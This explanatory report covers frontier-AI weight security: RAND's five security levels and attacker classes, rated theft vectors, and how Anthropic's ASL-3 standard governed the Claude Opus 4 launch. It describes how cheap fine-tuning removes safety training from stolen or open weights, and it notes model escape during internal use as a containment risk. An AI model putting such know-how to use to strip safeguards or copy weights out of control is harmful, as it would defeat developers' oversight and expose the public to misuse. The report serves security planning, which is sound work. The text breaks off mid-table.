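# Judging whether model-weight security is sufficient for frontier AI launches

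## What is weight security, and why is it part of a risk assessment?

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has a copy can run the model on their own computers, beyond the control of the company that made it. Weight security is the set of measures that keep unauthorised people or programs from copying or altering the weights. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, including Anthropic (the developer of Claude), OpenAI and Google DeepMind, once left this work to their security departments. Since 2023, several of them have made it part of the risk assessment that precedes a launch. Before such a company trains, uses or releases a model of a given capability, someone has to find that its security is good enough, a finding called a security readiness judgment.

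### Where the weights are

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, gives two reasons for treating weights as the asset most worth guarding. The first is that they are the product of everything expensive that goes into a model, namely computing power, data and improvements in method. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The second is that weights are easier to guard than most of what surrounds them. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice, whereas an engineer can memorise the model's architecture, its structure before training begins. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) similarly contrasts weights, which a company can gather on a few secured servers, with research know-how, which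 is spread across code, documents, conversations and memories.

A model in commercial use exists in more than one place. RAND listed five environments that need protection: the cluster that trains the model, the systems on which researchers modify it, internal deployment for the company's own staff, the public service that answers customers, and machines on which a separate organisation runs the model independently. Some of that hardware belongs to cloud companies and other partners, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) requires the company to document how its models will meet the required standard in such third-party environments too. One forgotten and badly protected copy is enough to defeat otherwise thorough security, which is why RAND's urgent recommendations included moving all copies onto a few monitored systems and cutting the number of people with access. Most people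 who work with a model need only its answers, so they can do their work without access to the weights.

### What a thief gains

Several safeguards apply when a customer uses a frontier model through an app or through the programming interface (API) that its developer sells to other businesses. The model is trained to refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs screen inputs and outputs. The developer also keeps logs and can close accounts. All of these except the refusals run on the developer's side, so they don't apply to a thief who takes the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that even when a developer ships a screening model with the weights, anyone who has the weights can trivially switch it off.

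The refusals are copied along with the weights, because training put them there, but they are easy to remove by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a small set of examples. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports two earlier results: Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model from 2023, with less than $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues needed roughly a hundred examples for a similar attack. More recently, the UK AI Security Institute found in 2025 that a few dozen examples and minutes of fine-tuning were enough, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). Researchers have also tried to make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge so that fine-tuning has nothing to recover. But others have broken leading versions of that technique by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples, and a capable model can relearn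 the missing knowledge from its prompt. Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, because they are the closest available substitute for a stolen model.

Running a stolen model costs little compared with training it. RAND put the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and thought that a thief might infer the architecture from the weights. The developer also cannot take back a stolen copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the release of open weights as irreversible because anyone can keep, change and share their copy, and the same is true of stolen weights that someone passes on. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could strip the safeguards and then redistribute the model at scale.

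*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that keeping weights private does not fix the underlying weakness, which is that fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training. Many companies that keep their weights private sell fine-tuning as a service, and researchers used OpenAI's service to compromise the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The objection seems right, but a company that runs the fine-tuning service can filter the training data, test the result and withdraw the model, none of which it can do with a stolen copy.

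Theft also differs from distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US security agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based firms had done this to American models on an industrial scale. Distillation produces an imitation rather than the model itself, and the developer has a chance of detecting it because the rival has to use the product.

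The original Llama's weights leaked in March 2023, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, and RAND counted at least one leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Public cases are probably a poor guide to how often weights are leaked or stolen, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

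### How theft undoes a safety argument

The case for releasing a powerful model usually covers four questions: what the model can do, who can access it, what safeguards prevent misuse, and how much risk remains. Suppose a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon, and anyone with an account can access it. The safeguards are refusals, screening, monitoring and bans. The remaining risk is that someone occasionally finds a trick that gets past all of them before the company notices, and the company may reasonably judge that risk to be small.

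Every step after the capability assumes that the dangerous person uses the product. If that person has the weights, access no longer depends on an account, the safeguards drop out, and the remaining risk is about as large as the capability allows. As a rough formula:

total risk ≈ R(product) + p × R(stolen)

Here R(product) is the expected harm through the guarded product, p is the chance that a malicious actor obtains the weights, and R(stolen) is the expected harm if one does. Better screening lowers only R(product), while weight security lowers p. Nobody can measure p directly, so the formula helps organize the argument but can't be used to calculate the risk. R(stolen) rises as models improve, so a chance of theft that was tolerable for one model may be too high for its successor, which would then need stronger security.

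Weight security matters less in the risk assessment of a weak model, because R(stolen) is close to zero and theft is mainly a commercial loss. RAND saw no value in securing particular copies of a model that its developer has already made public, and noted a lively debate over how much different models need to be secured, if at all.

The risk of theft also affects how companies test capability. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) chose to judge a model by its underlying knowledge and abilities, regardless of its refusals, because a thief could almost certainly remove the refusals by fine-tuning for less than 1% of the cost of training. The 2025 version keeps this principle. Testers should assume that theft is possible, test models without the safety training that might hide an ability, and leave a safety margin in case someone steals the model in the months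 after the test and improves it.

### Thresholds, frameworks and the two teams

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it, or once the developer can no longer show that the model falls short of it. The bioweapon example above is close to one of Anthropic's thresholds. Another is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. For that threshold, the 2025 policy makes security a requirement in its own right. It requires the ASL-3 Security Standard, which means being highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal weights, but not the matching standard for safeguards around the product.

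A frontier safety framework is a published policy that ties such thresholds to safeguards and to decisions about training and release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was an early example, and OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework.

Judgments under these frameworks rely on the work of two groups of staff. The security team builds, runs and tests the defences. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic planned to review infrastructure changes, hire outside specialists to attack its systems, monitor who accesses the weights, and plant decoys (including fake model weights) to catch intruders. The risk unit assesses catastrophic risk and prepares the case for or against a launch. At Anthropic, that case includes a Safeguards Report, which argues that the required safeguards are in place.

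Neither group can settle the matter alone. Security engineers may know how hard the weights are to steal but not what a terrorist group could do with them, and a biosecurity specialist in the risk unit may know only the second. RAND added that policymakers need some way to see how a company's measures translate into actual security, because one security team's idiosyncratic view can affect the public when a theft would cause harm far outside the company.

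### Existing, working, sufficing

People often confuse three questions about weight security: whether controls exist, whether they work, and whether they are sufficient against a specified attacker. For example, a developer may have a rule that nobody can access the weights without a colleague's approval, but the rule may not be enforced, and even if it is, it may not stop that attacker.

Under Anthropic's October 2024 plans, an employee would need a hardware key, a stated justification and another employee's approval to get temporary access with the fewest permissions possible. The plans were explicitly non-binding, although many of the listed measures were already in place. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards listed "two-party authorization" among the security enhancements, alongside limits on how much data can flow out of the network.

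A security rule can fail in practice if, for example, colleagues approve every request without reading it or an old server sits outside the system. Only testing will reveal such failures, so the 2025 policy calls for audits that sample whether controls operate effectively and for periodic attacks by independent experts.

Even if the rule works exactly as its designers intended, it will stop one disgruntled employee but not two who collude, and it may not stop an intelligence service that has found an unknown flaw in the approval software. Security can only be sufficient against a particular attacker, so a description such as "strong" or "industry-leading" is incomplete without naming the attacker. RAND built its five security levels around five classes of attacker for this reason. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask what an organisation would probably need if it wanted to secure a given asset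 against an adversary of a given capability. Strength in one area also does not make up for a gap in another, so excellent software defences are little help against a bribed employee.

Even a good answer leaves open which attacker the company should be ready for. RAND declined to specify one, but pointed to considerations such as the model's capabilities, the threat they might pose to national security, and whether comparable capabilities are already available by other means. A security audit will not answer these questions, which largely belong in a risk assessment.

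### From good practice to a condition, July to September 2023

Anthropic's post *Frontier Model Security* (25 July 2023) argued that frontier models need security "far exceeding standard practices for other commercial technologies". Its main proposal was two-party control over every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying them. Anthropic also recommended two existing secure software development standards that together would make a deployed model traceable to its developer, and it suggested that governments write both practices into their purchasing rules. The company was still putting these measures in place itself. It expected to need more protection as models grew more capable, but the post didn't tie any control to a particular capability or set any consequence for a model if a control was late.

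Eight weeks later, on 19 September, Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy. It set up AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It also separated deployment risks, which arise when people use a model, from "containment risks", which arise from merely possessing one. The leading example of a containment risk was theft, and the other was a model escaping during internal use. For ASL-2, where Anthropic placed its models at the time, security had to hold against opportunistic attackers. For ASL-3, security had to make theft unlikely to succeed for non-state attackers and impossible for states without significant expense.

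Under the policy, Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) and every three months, using tests designed to give warning before the model reached the real threshold. If a test gave warning and the security for the next level was ready, training could continue. If the security was not ready, training would pause while staff checked whether the warning was correct, and if the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the security was in place. If a model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and the chief executive and the head of information security would be among those deciding whether to delete them. The company also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to requiring similar security from its distribution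 partners by contract.

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement to the British government, called the commitment to pause or delay "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. In July a late security project was a problem for the security team, but from September it was a reason to stop training, which gave researchers and executives a direct interest in the team's timetable. The security check also moved to well before release, since a thief can take a model that no customer has used. Because the policy described its security goal in terms of attackers, people could at least argue about whether the company had met it.

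Such an argument would have been hard to settle, because the policy gave no figure for "unlikely" or "significant expense". Its appendix listed security themes, with a fuller list to follow once RAND had finished its study. Anthropic judged its own compliance, and its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies. The appendix did call for external reviews of the company's security and for outside validation such as SOC 2, a common auditing standard. In announcing the policy, Anthropic (2023) called the commitments a "current best guess". In its 2024 study, RAND observed that frameworks of this kind had still not defined concrete plans for security measures, and it offered its own security levels as a rough blueprint.

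## How do RAND's security levels define enough protection?

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) sorts would-be thieves into five classes, estimates which methods each class could use, and describes five security systems that would probably keep them out. A company that claims Security Level 3 (SL3) is therefore claiming that it can probably stop a particular class of thief. Google DeepMind has since tied its capability thresholds to these levels, and Anthropic's 2026 policy refers to SL4.

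### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls each class an operational capacity (OC) and describes it by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Other advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
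| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for an insider, access to sensitive resources |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, state interception of communications |
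| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Each class includes the abilities of the classes below it. An operation's class depends on its resources, and the class names are only examples. One country can therefore appear in two classes. The top cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for their few highest priorities. The claim that a model is "secure against states" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies how high a priority the model is for the state.

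OC3 unusually combines criminal gangs with the company's own staff. A senior researcher who decides to steal a model has far less money and hacking skill than a gang, but already has access that a gang would have to gain. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment, and its SL3 benchmark contains the measures needed for both. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard, by contrast, does not cover sophisticated insiders.

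### Thirty-eight attack vectors

RAND defines an attack vector as a method that brings a thief closer to the weights. It found and rated these vectors by searching the literature and interviewing 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and four had previously worked at such companies. The rest were government security officials, security specialists from industry and experts on insider threats. AI companies therefore had a large say in the scale that outsiders now use to judge those companies, although their staff also know the systems best.

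The researchers included an attack vector if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that were not public. They listed 38 vectors in nine categories. The experts then helped to score each vector's feasibility for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The table gives one example from each category, with scores from Nevo and colleagues.

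| Category | Vectors | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Finding and exploiting individual unknown flaws | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Deliberate backdoors in its algorithms or products | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
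| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Additional, less secure copies of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Extracting a model through its answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Compromising code that the company builds into its own | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
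| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. The estimate is for one operation by the most capable kind of attacker in the class, against an average technology company with only basic (SL1) protection. If the vector is defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the estimate is for a company that has that defence. An attack counts as a success if it helps the thief get closer to the weights, even if stealing them requires other attacks.

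These scores are informed opinion. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of figures, so RAND describes the scores as a "center of mass" of their views. It overruled an expert only when known attacks contradicted the expert's estimate. The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and about attackers up to OC3. They disagreed much more about spies, physical intrusion and the abilities of states, so the scores are least certain for the attackers that are hardest to stop.

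The scores show a clear break between OC3 and OC4. Nine vectors, including armed break-ins and planting a spy among job candidates, get a 1 for every class up to OC3 and a higher score for OC4 or OC5. (The study's text gives the number of such vectors as eight in one place and about a dozen in another.) A company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against any of these vectors.

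### What each level adds

The five levels correspond to the five attacker classes, and each includes every control from the levels below. RAND defines an SL1 system as one that "can likely thwart amateur attempts". The SL1 benchmark is ordinary good practice: multifactor login, access controls and logs for sensitive assets, regular software updates, and best-effort encryption of the weights.

An SL2 system "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts", meaning attacks that are untargeted or involve moderate effort. To reach SL2, a company keeps weights only on servers, not laptops, and tracks every copy. It also guards its data centres, logs all sensitive interactions and brings in outside reviewers. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at this level.

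An SL3 system "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". Employees can reach the weights only through software designed to make copying difficult, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The company also runs an insider threat programme, sets traps for intruders, and pays an elite outside team to attack its systems, giving the team access to its designs and code.

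At SL4, the system "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions". The company builds its most critical protections into hardware instead of trusting software. One of these physically limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At 10 kilobytes per second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take more than three years. But the same limit would also restrict the model's output to roughly 2,500 tokens a second, far too few for a popular service. This helps explain why the experts argued heatedly over whether such limits are practical. Other SL4 controls include vetting investors and confidential computing, which protects weights from the rest of the machine even while the model runs.

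RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5, saying only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. At this level, the weights stay on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving users. A supervisor accompanies everyone who enters the facility, and the model takes the same time to produce every answer so that response times reveal no information. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. It thought the missing measures might take about five years to develop and would probably need help from the national security community.

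RAND hedges the definitions themselves. The first four include the word "likely", and those of SL2, SL4 and SL5 require stopping only "most" of the relevant operations. Nevo and colleagues call the lists of controls "preliminary" benchmarks that "roughly" achieve the levels. The experts largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about details at SL3. Above that, they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

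### From a score to a level

The vector in the first row of the table shows how scores become requirements. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so called because the maker has had no days to fix it. Prompt updating, the standard defence against known flaws, does not protect against zero-days.

RAND scores attackers from OC1 to OC5 at 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5 for finding and exploiting individual zero-days. An amateur (OC1) has at most a 20% chance of success. RAND generally places a countermeasure at the lowest security level whose attacker scores above 1, so countermeasures to this threat start at SL2, where an opportunistic professional has a 20 to 40% chance. At OC3 the chance rises to 60 to 80%. A company that wants to claim SL3 therefore has to assume that the attacker can already get through some of its software, and the benchmark requires two independent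 layers of security so that exploiting one vulnerability is not enough.

OC4 and OC5 both score 5 here, yet SL4 requires four independent layers and SL5 requires eight. A neighbouring vector helps to explain the difference. For direct access to zero-days at scale, meaning a ready stock of them, the scores are 1, 1, 2, 4, 5. An attacker with a stock can use one flaw after another. Suppose, purely for illustration, that such an attacker has a 70% chance of getting through any one layer. The chance of getting through all of them is

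0.7² ≈ 49% for two layers, 0.7⁴ ≈ 24% for four, and 0.7⁸ ≈ 6% for eight.

The calculation holds only if the layers really are independent. If one administrator's account can switch off all eight, the company has one layer.

Layers also help only against a thief who has to pass through them. Imagine that a company builds SL4 storage for its weights, and that a research team has left a copy on an ordinary server after an experiment. An OC3 group has a 40 to 60% chance of exploiting an additional copy of this kind, and an OC4 operation has more than 80%. Neither needs to touch the SL4 storage. The company can claim only the level that the forgotten server would support, which may be SL1. In general:

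level of the system = the lowest level among all the separate routes to the weights

Bribing an engineer with access is another such route, and it scores 4 for OC3. Some weaknesses don't lower the level, because they only get a thief as far as the next layer. But Nevo and colleagues judged that in most cases, being vulnerable to a single attack vector can compromise an organisation's security.

Each score covers one operation, so it understates the risk from repeated attempts. A 20% chance of success is the top of the band that RAND treats as "likely infeasible", but if five independent attempts each have that chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

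### What a level does not tell

RAND calls its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and intends them to inform a security team's decisions, not replace them. No one awards the levels, so a company that says it meets SL3 is usually giving its own interpretation of benchmarks that RAND expected to need corrections.

RAND also doesn't specify how often thieves succeed at each level, because its definitions use the word "likely" without putting a figure on it. The percentages behind the scores describe single attack methods against a company with SL1 protection, and nobody has measured how often OC3 attackers defeat an SL3 system. It would be hard to estimate that rate from past breaches, because so many state attacks never become public.

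The levels also don't specify which models need which protection. They cover only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, not secretly altering a model or shutting it down. In most of its analysis, RAND assumed that a hostile state would be foreign. A company whose own government is willing to raid it will find it much harder to protect its weights than the levels suggest.

### Turning SL5 into a plan

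Since 2024, most work on the levels has focused on the top of the scale. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of detailed requirements. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded a year earlier. The acknowledged contributors include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, although being listed does not imply endorsement.

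The aim is for companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It assumes the main customer will be a company close to automating AI research, which would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Such a company could tolerate a level of isolation that would make a public service unworkable.

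The draft repeats each relevant control from NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and adds what SL5 requires. For example, NIST's control on dual authorisation requires two people to approve certain commands but lets each organisation choose which ones. The SL5 draft suggests including operations on protected models and their encryption keys. For operations on weights, at least one approver must hold the highest of five grades of staff clearance. The draft covers only part of what SL5 needs, and later versions are meant to add most of the controls that the US government already uses for highly sensitive systems.

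Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping a company's research on an isolated network, with its models in smaller "Weight Enclaves" inside it. Only tested and signed code runs in an enclave, so researchers cannot experiment there interactively. A physical limit on bandwidth stops the weights from leaving over the network even if other defences fail, and larger transfers must go on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge in their draft that these restrictions may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They also list other unsolved problems, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an adversary has poisoned. Current AI chips are also inadequate because their makers' threat models exclude physical attacks.

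A company might still want to answer users' queries from an SL5 facility. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes one built only to run trained models. Its design uses data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction, and formal methods, which prove mathematically that a critical component meets its specification. The drawbacks are limited connectivity and fixed software.

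Nevo, who led the 2024 study, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies will not pay for all this alone. They bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft or a backdoor, and a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. Nevo wants the US government to organise a national effort covering software, hardware, staff, facilities and counterintelligence. It would begin with small pilot data centres that run models but do not train them. The government would then own full-scale sites and operate them with private partners, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. As with the Task Force, the goal is to have the option ready, and Nevo says preparing it need not slow AI development. That seems right for the preparation, but using SL5 would slow researchers considerably.

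### Research secrets need their own levels

A company could protect its weights perfectly and still lose the knowledge of how to make them. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. They kept the five classes of attacker and defined five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), using a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts. Six of their 44 attack vectors are specific to insights, including drawing a secret out of someone in conversation and reading it over their shoulder.

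Limiting bandwidth doesn't protect a secret that fits into a sentence, so the main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing research so that few people know all of it. At ISL2, this is an informal habit of telling only the teams that need to know. By ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, and ISL5 may involve travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that traditional cybersecurity experts doubted whether some of the physical measures were worth the cost, while intelligence experts mostly thought them essential.

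A company can be at different levels on the two scales. It might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights. A statement that a company "is at SL4" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the company is protecting at that level.

### Written policy and real resistance

A common criticism of formal security levels is that they reward companies for producing documents. Staff may treat the controls as a checklist, and an auditor can confirm that a policy exists far more easily than that it would stop a spy. Having controls is then confused with having sufficient ones. The wording of the controls can make this worse. One SL5 control is the "strict limitation of external connections to the completely isolated network". A completely isolated network has no external connections to limit, but in practice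 an administrator could satisfy the rule by keeping a growing file of approved exceptions.

The history of software security gives the criticism some support. According to *On AI Security*, the field moved over 30 years from attacking finished programs, to analysing their code and design, to de facto standards for assessing a company's processes. RAND recognised the danger in its own approach, warning that an overly prescriptive framework can draw attention away from an organisation's specific needs. It also noted that US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft had all suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. The SL5 draft also leaves much to the company, which designates the models that need SL5 and whose own chief security officer or site manager accredits the secure facility.

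The best reply is that RAND defines each level by the attacker it should stop, and the controls are an estimate of the minimum needed. A company that has every document in order but has forgotten a copy of its weights has not reached SL3. The benchmarks also require testing, which at SL3 includes the well-funded outside attack team. SL4 adds repeated automated and manual attempts to steal the company's own weights. Without levels, companies left to set their own goals can reach very different ideas of what robust security requires, and outsiders have no standard to hold them to. A later RAND study of how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors enforce security standards concluded that written requirements need verification, enforcement and capable institutions behind them, so on that view the problem is using the lists without that support.

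The reply is persuasive up to SL3, because a company can hire testers who attack much as criminals do. It is weaker for SL4 and SL5. Nevo notes that commercial testers cannot replicate the techniques of advanced state operations, and proposes that the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical intrusion and insider credentials. Until someone runs such tests, a claim to have reached SL4 or SL5 will depend largely on the list of controls and on expert opinion about whether those controls are enough.

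## How did the ASL-3 Security Standard govern the launch of Claude Opus 4?

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 Security Standard. Anthropic had not established that the model needed this much protection, but its Responsible Scaling Policy required it unless the company could show that the model fell short of a capability threshold. That version of the policy had taken effect eight days earlier. Anthropic also published an account of its new safeguards, so outsiders can compare the written rule with the evidence for this launch.

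### The rule for launches and for training

Under version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic runs a full assessment whenever a model is notably more capable than the last one it assessed in full. This means a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. Staff then try to show that the model is unlikely to reach any capability threshold. They have to identify the most likely and most harmful ways to misuse it, show with strong test evidence that it lacks the necessary skills, and show that testers with a realistic attacker's resources cannot draw those skills out. They also informally forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests.

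If the staff succeed, the model stays under the ASL-2 Standard, whose security rules aim to stop most opportunistic attackers. If they fail, Anthropic will "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", even without proof that it has. Anthropic expected that a model might spend a substantial period neither demonstrably close to a threshold nor clearly below it. Under this rule, disagreement over borderline test results cannot delay the safeguards, but the company will sometimes protect a model more than it needs to.

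Once the rule applies, Anthropic must raise its safeguards to the ASL-3 level and test the model again to confirm that it does not need ASL-4. For the bioweapons threshold, it must meet both the security standard and the deployment standard, which covers misuse through the product. Staff write a Safeguards Report for each standard, and the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the case in the reports is good enough. If they approve, Anthropic may launch the model and continue training stronger ones.

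If the security is not ready, Anthropic first looks for an interim measure that gives the same assurance but takes less time. The policy's example is moving the weights to an isolated, single-purpose network. If no interim measure is good enough, Anthropic will delete the weights, though it expected to do so rarely. In the meantime, it may not train another model of equal or greater capability. If a model in training matches the effective compute of the one that triggered the requirement, staff pause training until the security standard is in place and the company has established that it is sufficient for the new model.

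Anthropic needs to meet only the security standard to continue training a model. A footnote to the policy exempts training from the deployment standard, presumably because customers cannot misuse a model they cannot access.

Suppose Anthropic cannot clear a model, A, and needs three months to finish upgrading its security and six to finish its new screening software. In the meantime, it could keep A's weights on an isolated network. It would have to pause training on a successor, B, when B caught up with A, but could resume once the security upgrade was finished. Customers would have to wait six months for A unless Anthropic also found an interim measure for the product, such as blocking every answer on the dangerous subject.

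The policy also had a looser rule for software skills. Anthropic would test whether a model could do a wide range of programming tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and would "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 Security Standard by the time a model could. Because this was only a goal, missing it would not by itself have stopped a launch.

Under another clause, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic's reasoning was that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and argue for regulation to the US government. Anthropic did not rely on this clause in its account of the Opus 4 launch.

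### Why Opus 4 came under the rule

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 describes the tests behind the decision. Most were rule-out tests, in which Anthropic treats a score below a set threshold as evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability. A few were rule-in tests, which have a higher threshold and are meant to identify a model that has the ability.

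The most direct test was a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources. The others could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic divides each score by the internet-only score and calls the result uplift:

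uplift of Opus 4 ≈ 63 ÷ 25 ≈ 2.5, and uplift of Sonnet 4 ≈ 42 ÷ 25 ≈ 1.7

Anthropic's threat analysis had treated an uplift of up to 2.8 as acceptable and an uplift of 5 or more as a significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was within the acceptable range, but the company judged it too close to the limit to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. That judgment seems right for such a small trial. The averages for the Opus 4 group and the internet-only group each had a margin of 13 percentage points either way. At the extremes of both margins, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) to about 6.3 (76 ÷ 12), a range that includes both 2.8 and 5.

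Other results were mixed. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72% on two long virology tasks, where a score above 80% would indicate the ability being tested and one below 50% would rule it out. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the model over three days and noted substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process. But Opus 4 beat human experts on only 17 of 33 questions about bioweapons, below the threshold of 27, and every participant in the planning trial made critical errors.

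Anthropic needed more judgment to decide about Sonnet 4. Its scores on the virology tasks, 55% and 63.5%, were in the middle range that was supposed to call for further evaluation. The participants in the planning trial had also used an early version that was probably less capable than the final one. Anthropic still concluded that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold. The low uplift supported this conclusion, as did Deloitte's finding that the model performed much like its predecessor and clearly below Opus 4. Anthropic therefore had to protect Sonnet 4's weights only against opportunistic thieves. The two models were released on the same day, and which one required stronger security depended on a capability test with a wide margin of error.

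Anthropic began the security work before it had these results. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after releasing the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that its next most advanced model would have ASL-3 protections even if tests had not yet shown a need for them. It wanted to have the protections ready before they became compulsory and to get practice in running them. In the launch announcement, Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

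Preparing early made it less likely that Anthropic would have to pause training, temporarily isolate the model or delete it, and its account of the launch mentions none of these steps. But the account doesn't say when the security standard was first in place, or when the company concluded that it could not rule out that the model needed it. Without those dates, an outsider can check that Anthropic had activated the safeguards by launch day, but not that it protected the model before then.

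### What the standard asks for

The goal of the ASL-3 Security Standard is for Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers include criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted attacks. The standard does not cover sophisticated insiders or states that target Anthropic specifically. Anthropic must satisfy four criteria to show that it has met the goal.

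| Criterion | What Anthropic must do | Activity or outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Link likely attackers to the assets they want and the methods they would use, and plan how to revise the analysis | An activity, although the analysis has to capture the risks "sufficiently" |
| Security frameworks | Follow and extend industry standards for access, trusted software, monitoring and staffing | Mostly activities, with some outcomes among them, such as running only trusted code and hardware |
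| Audits | Develop plans for independent checks, samples of whether controls work, and attacks by expert testers, and for sharing the findings with management | An activity, and strictly speaking only a plan for one |
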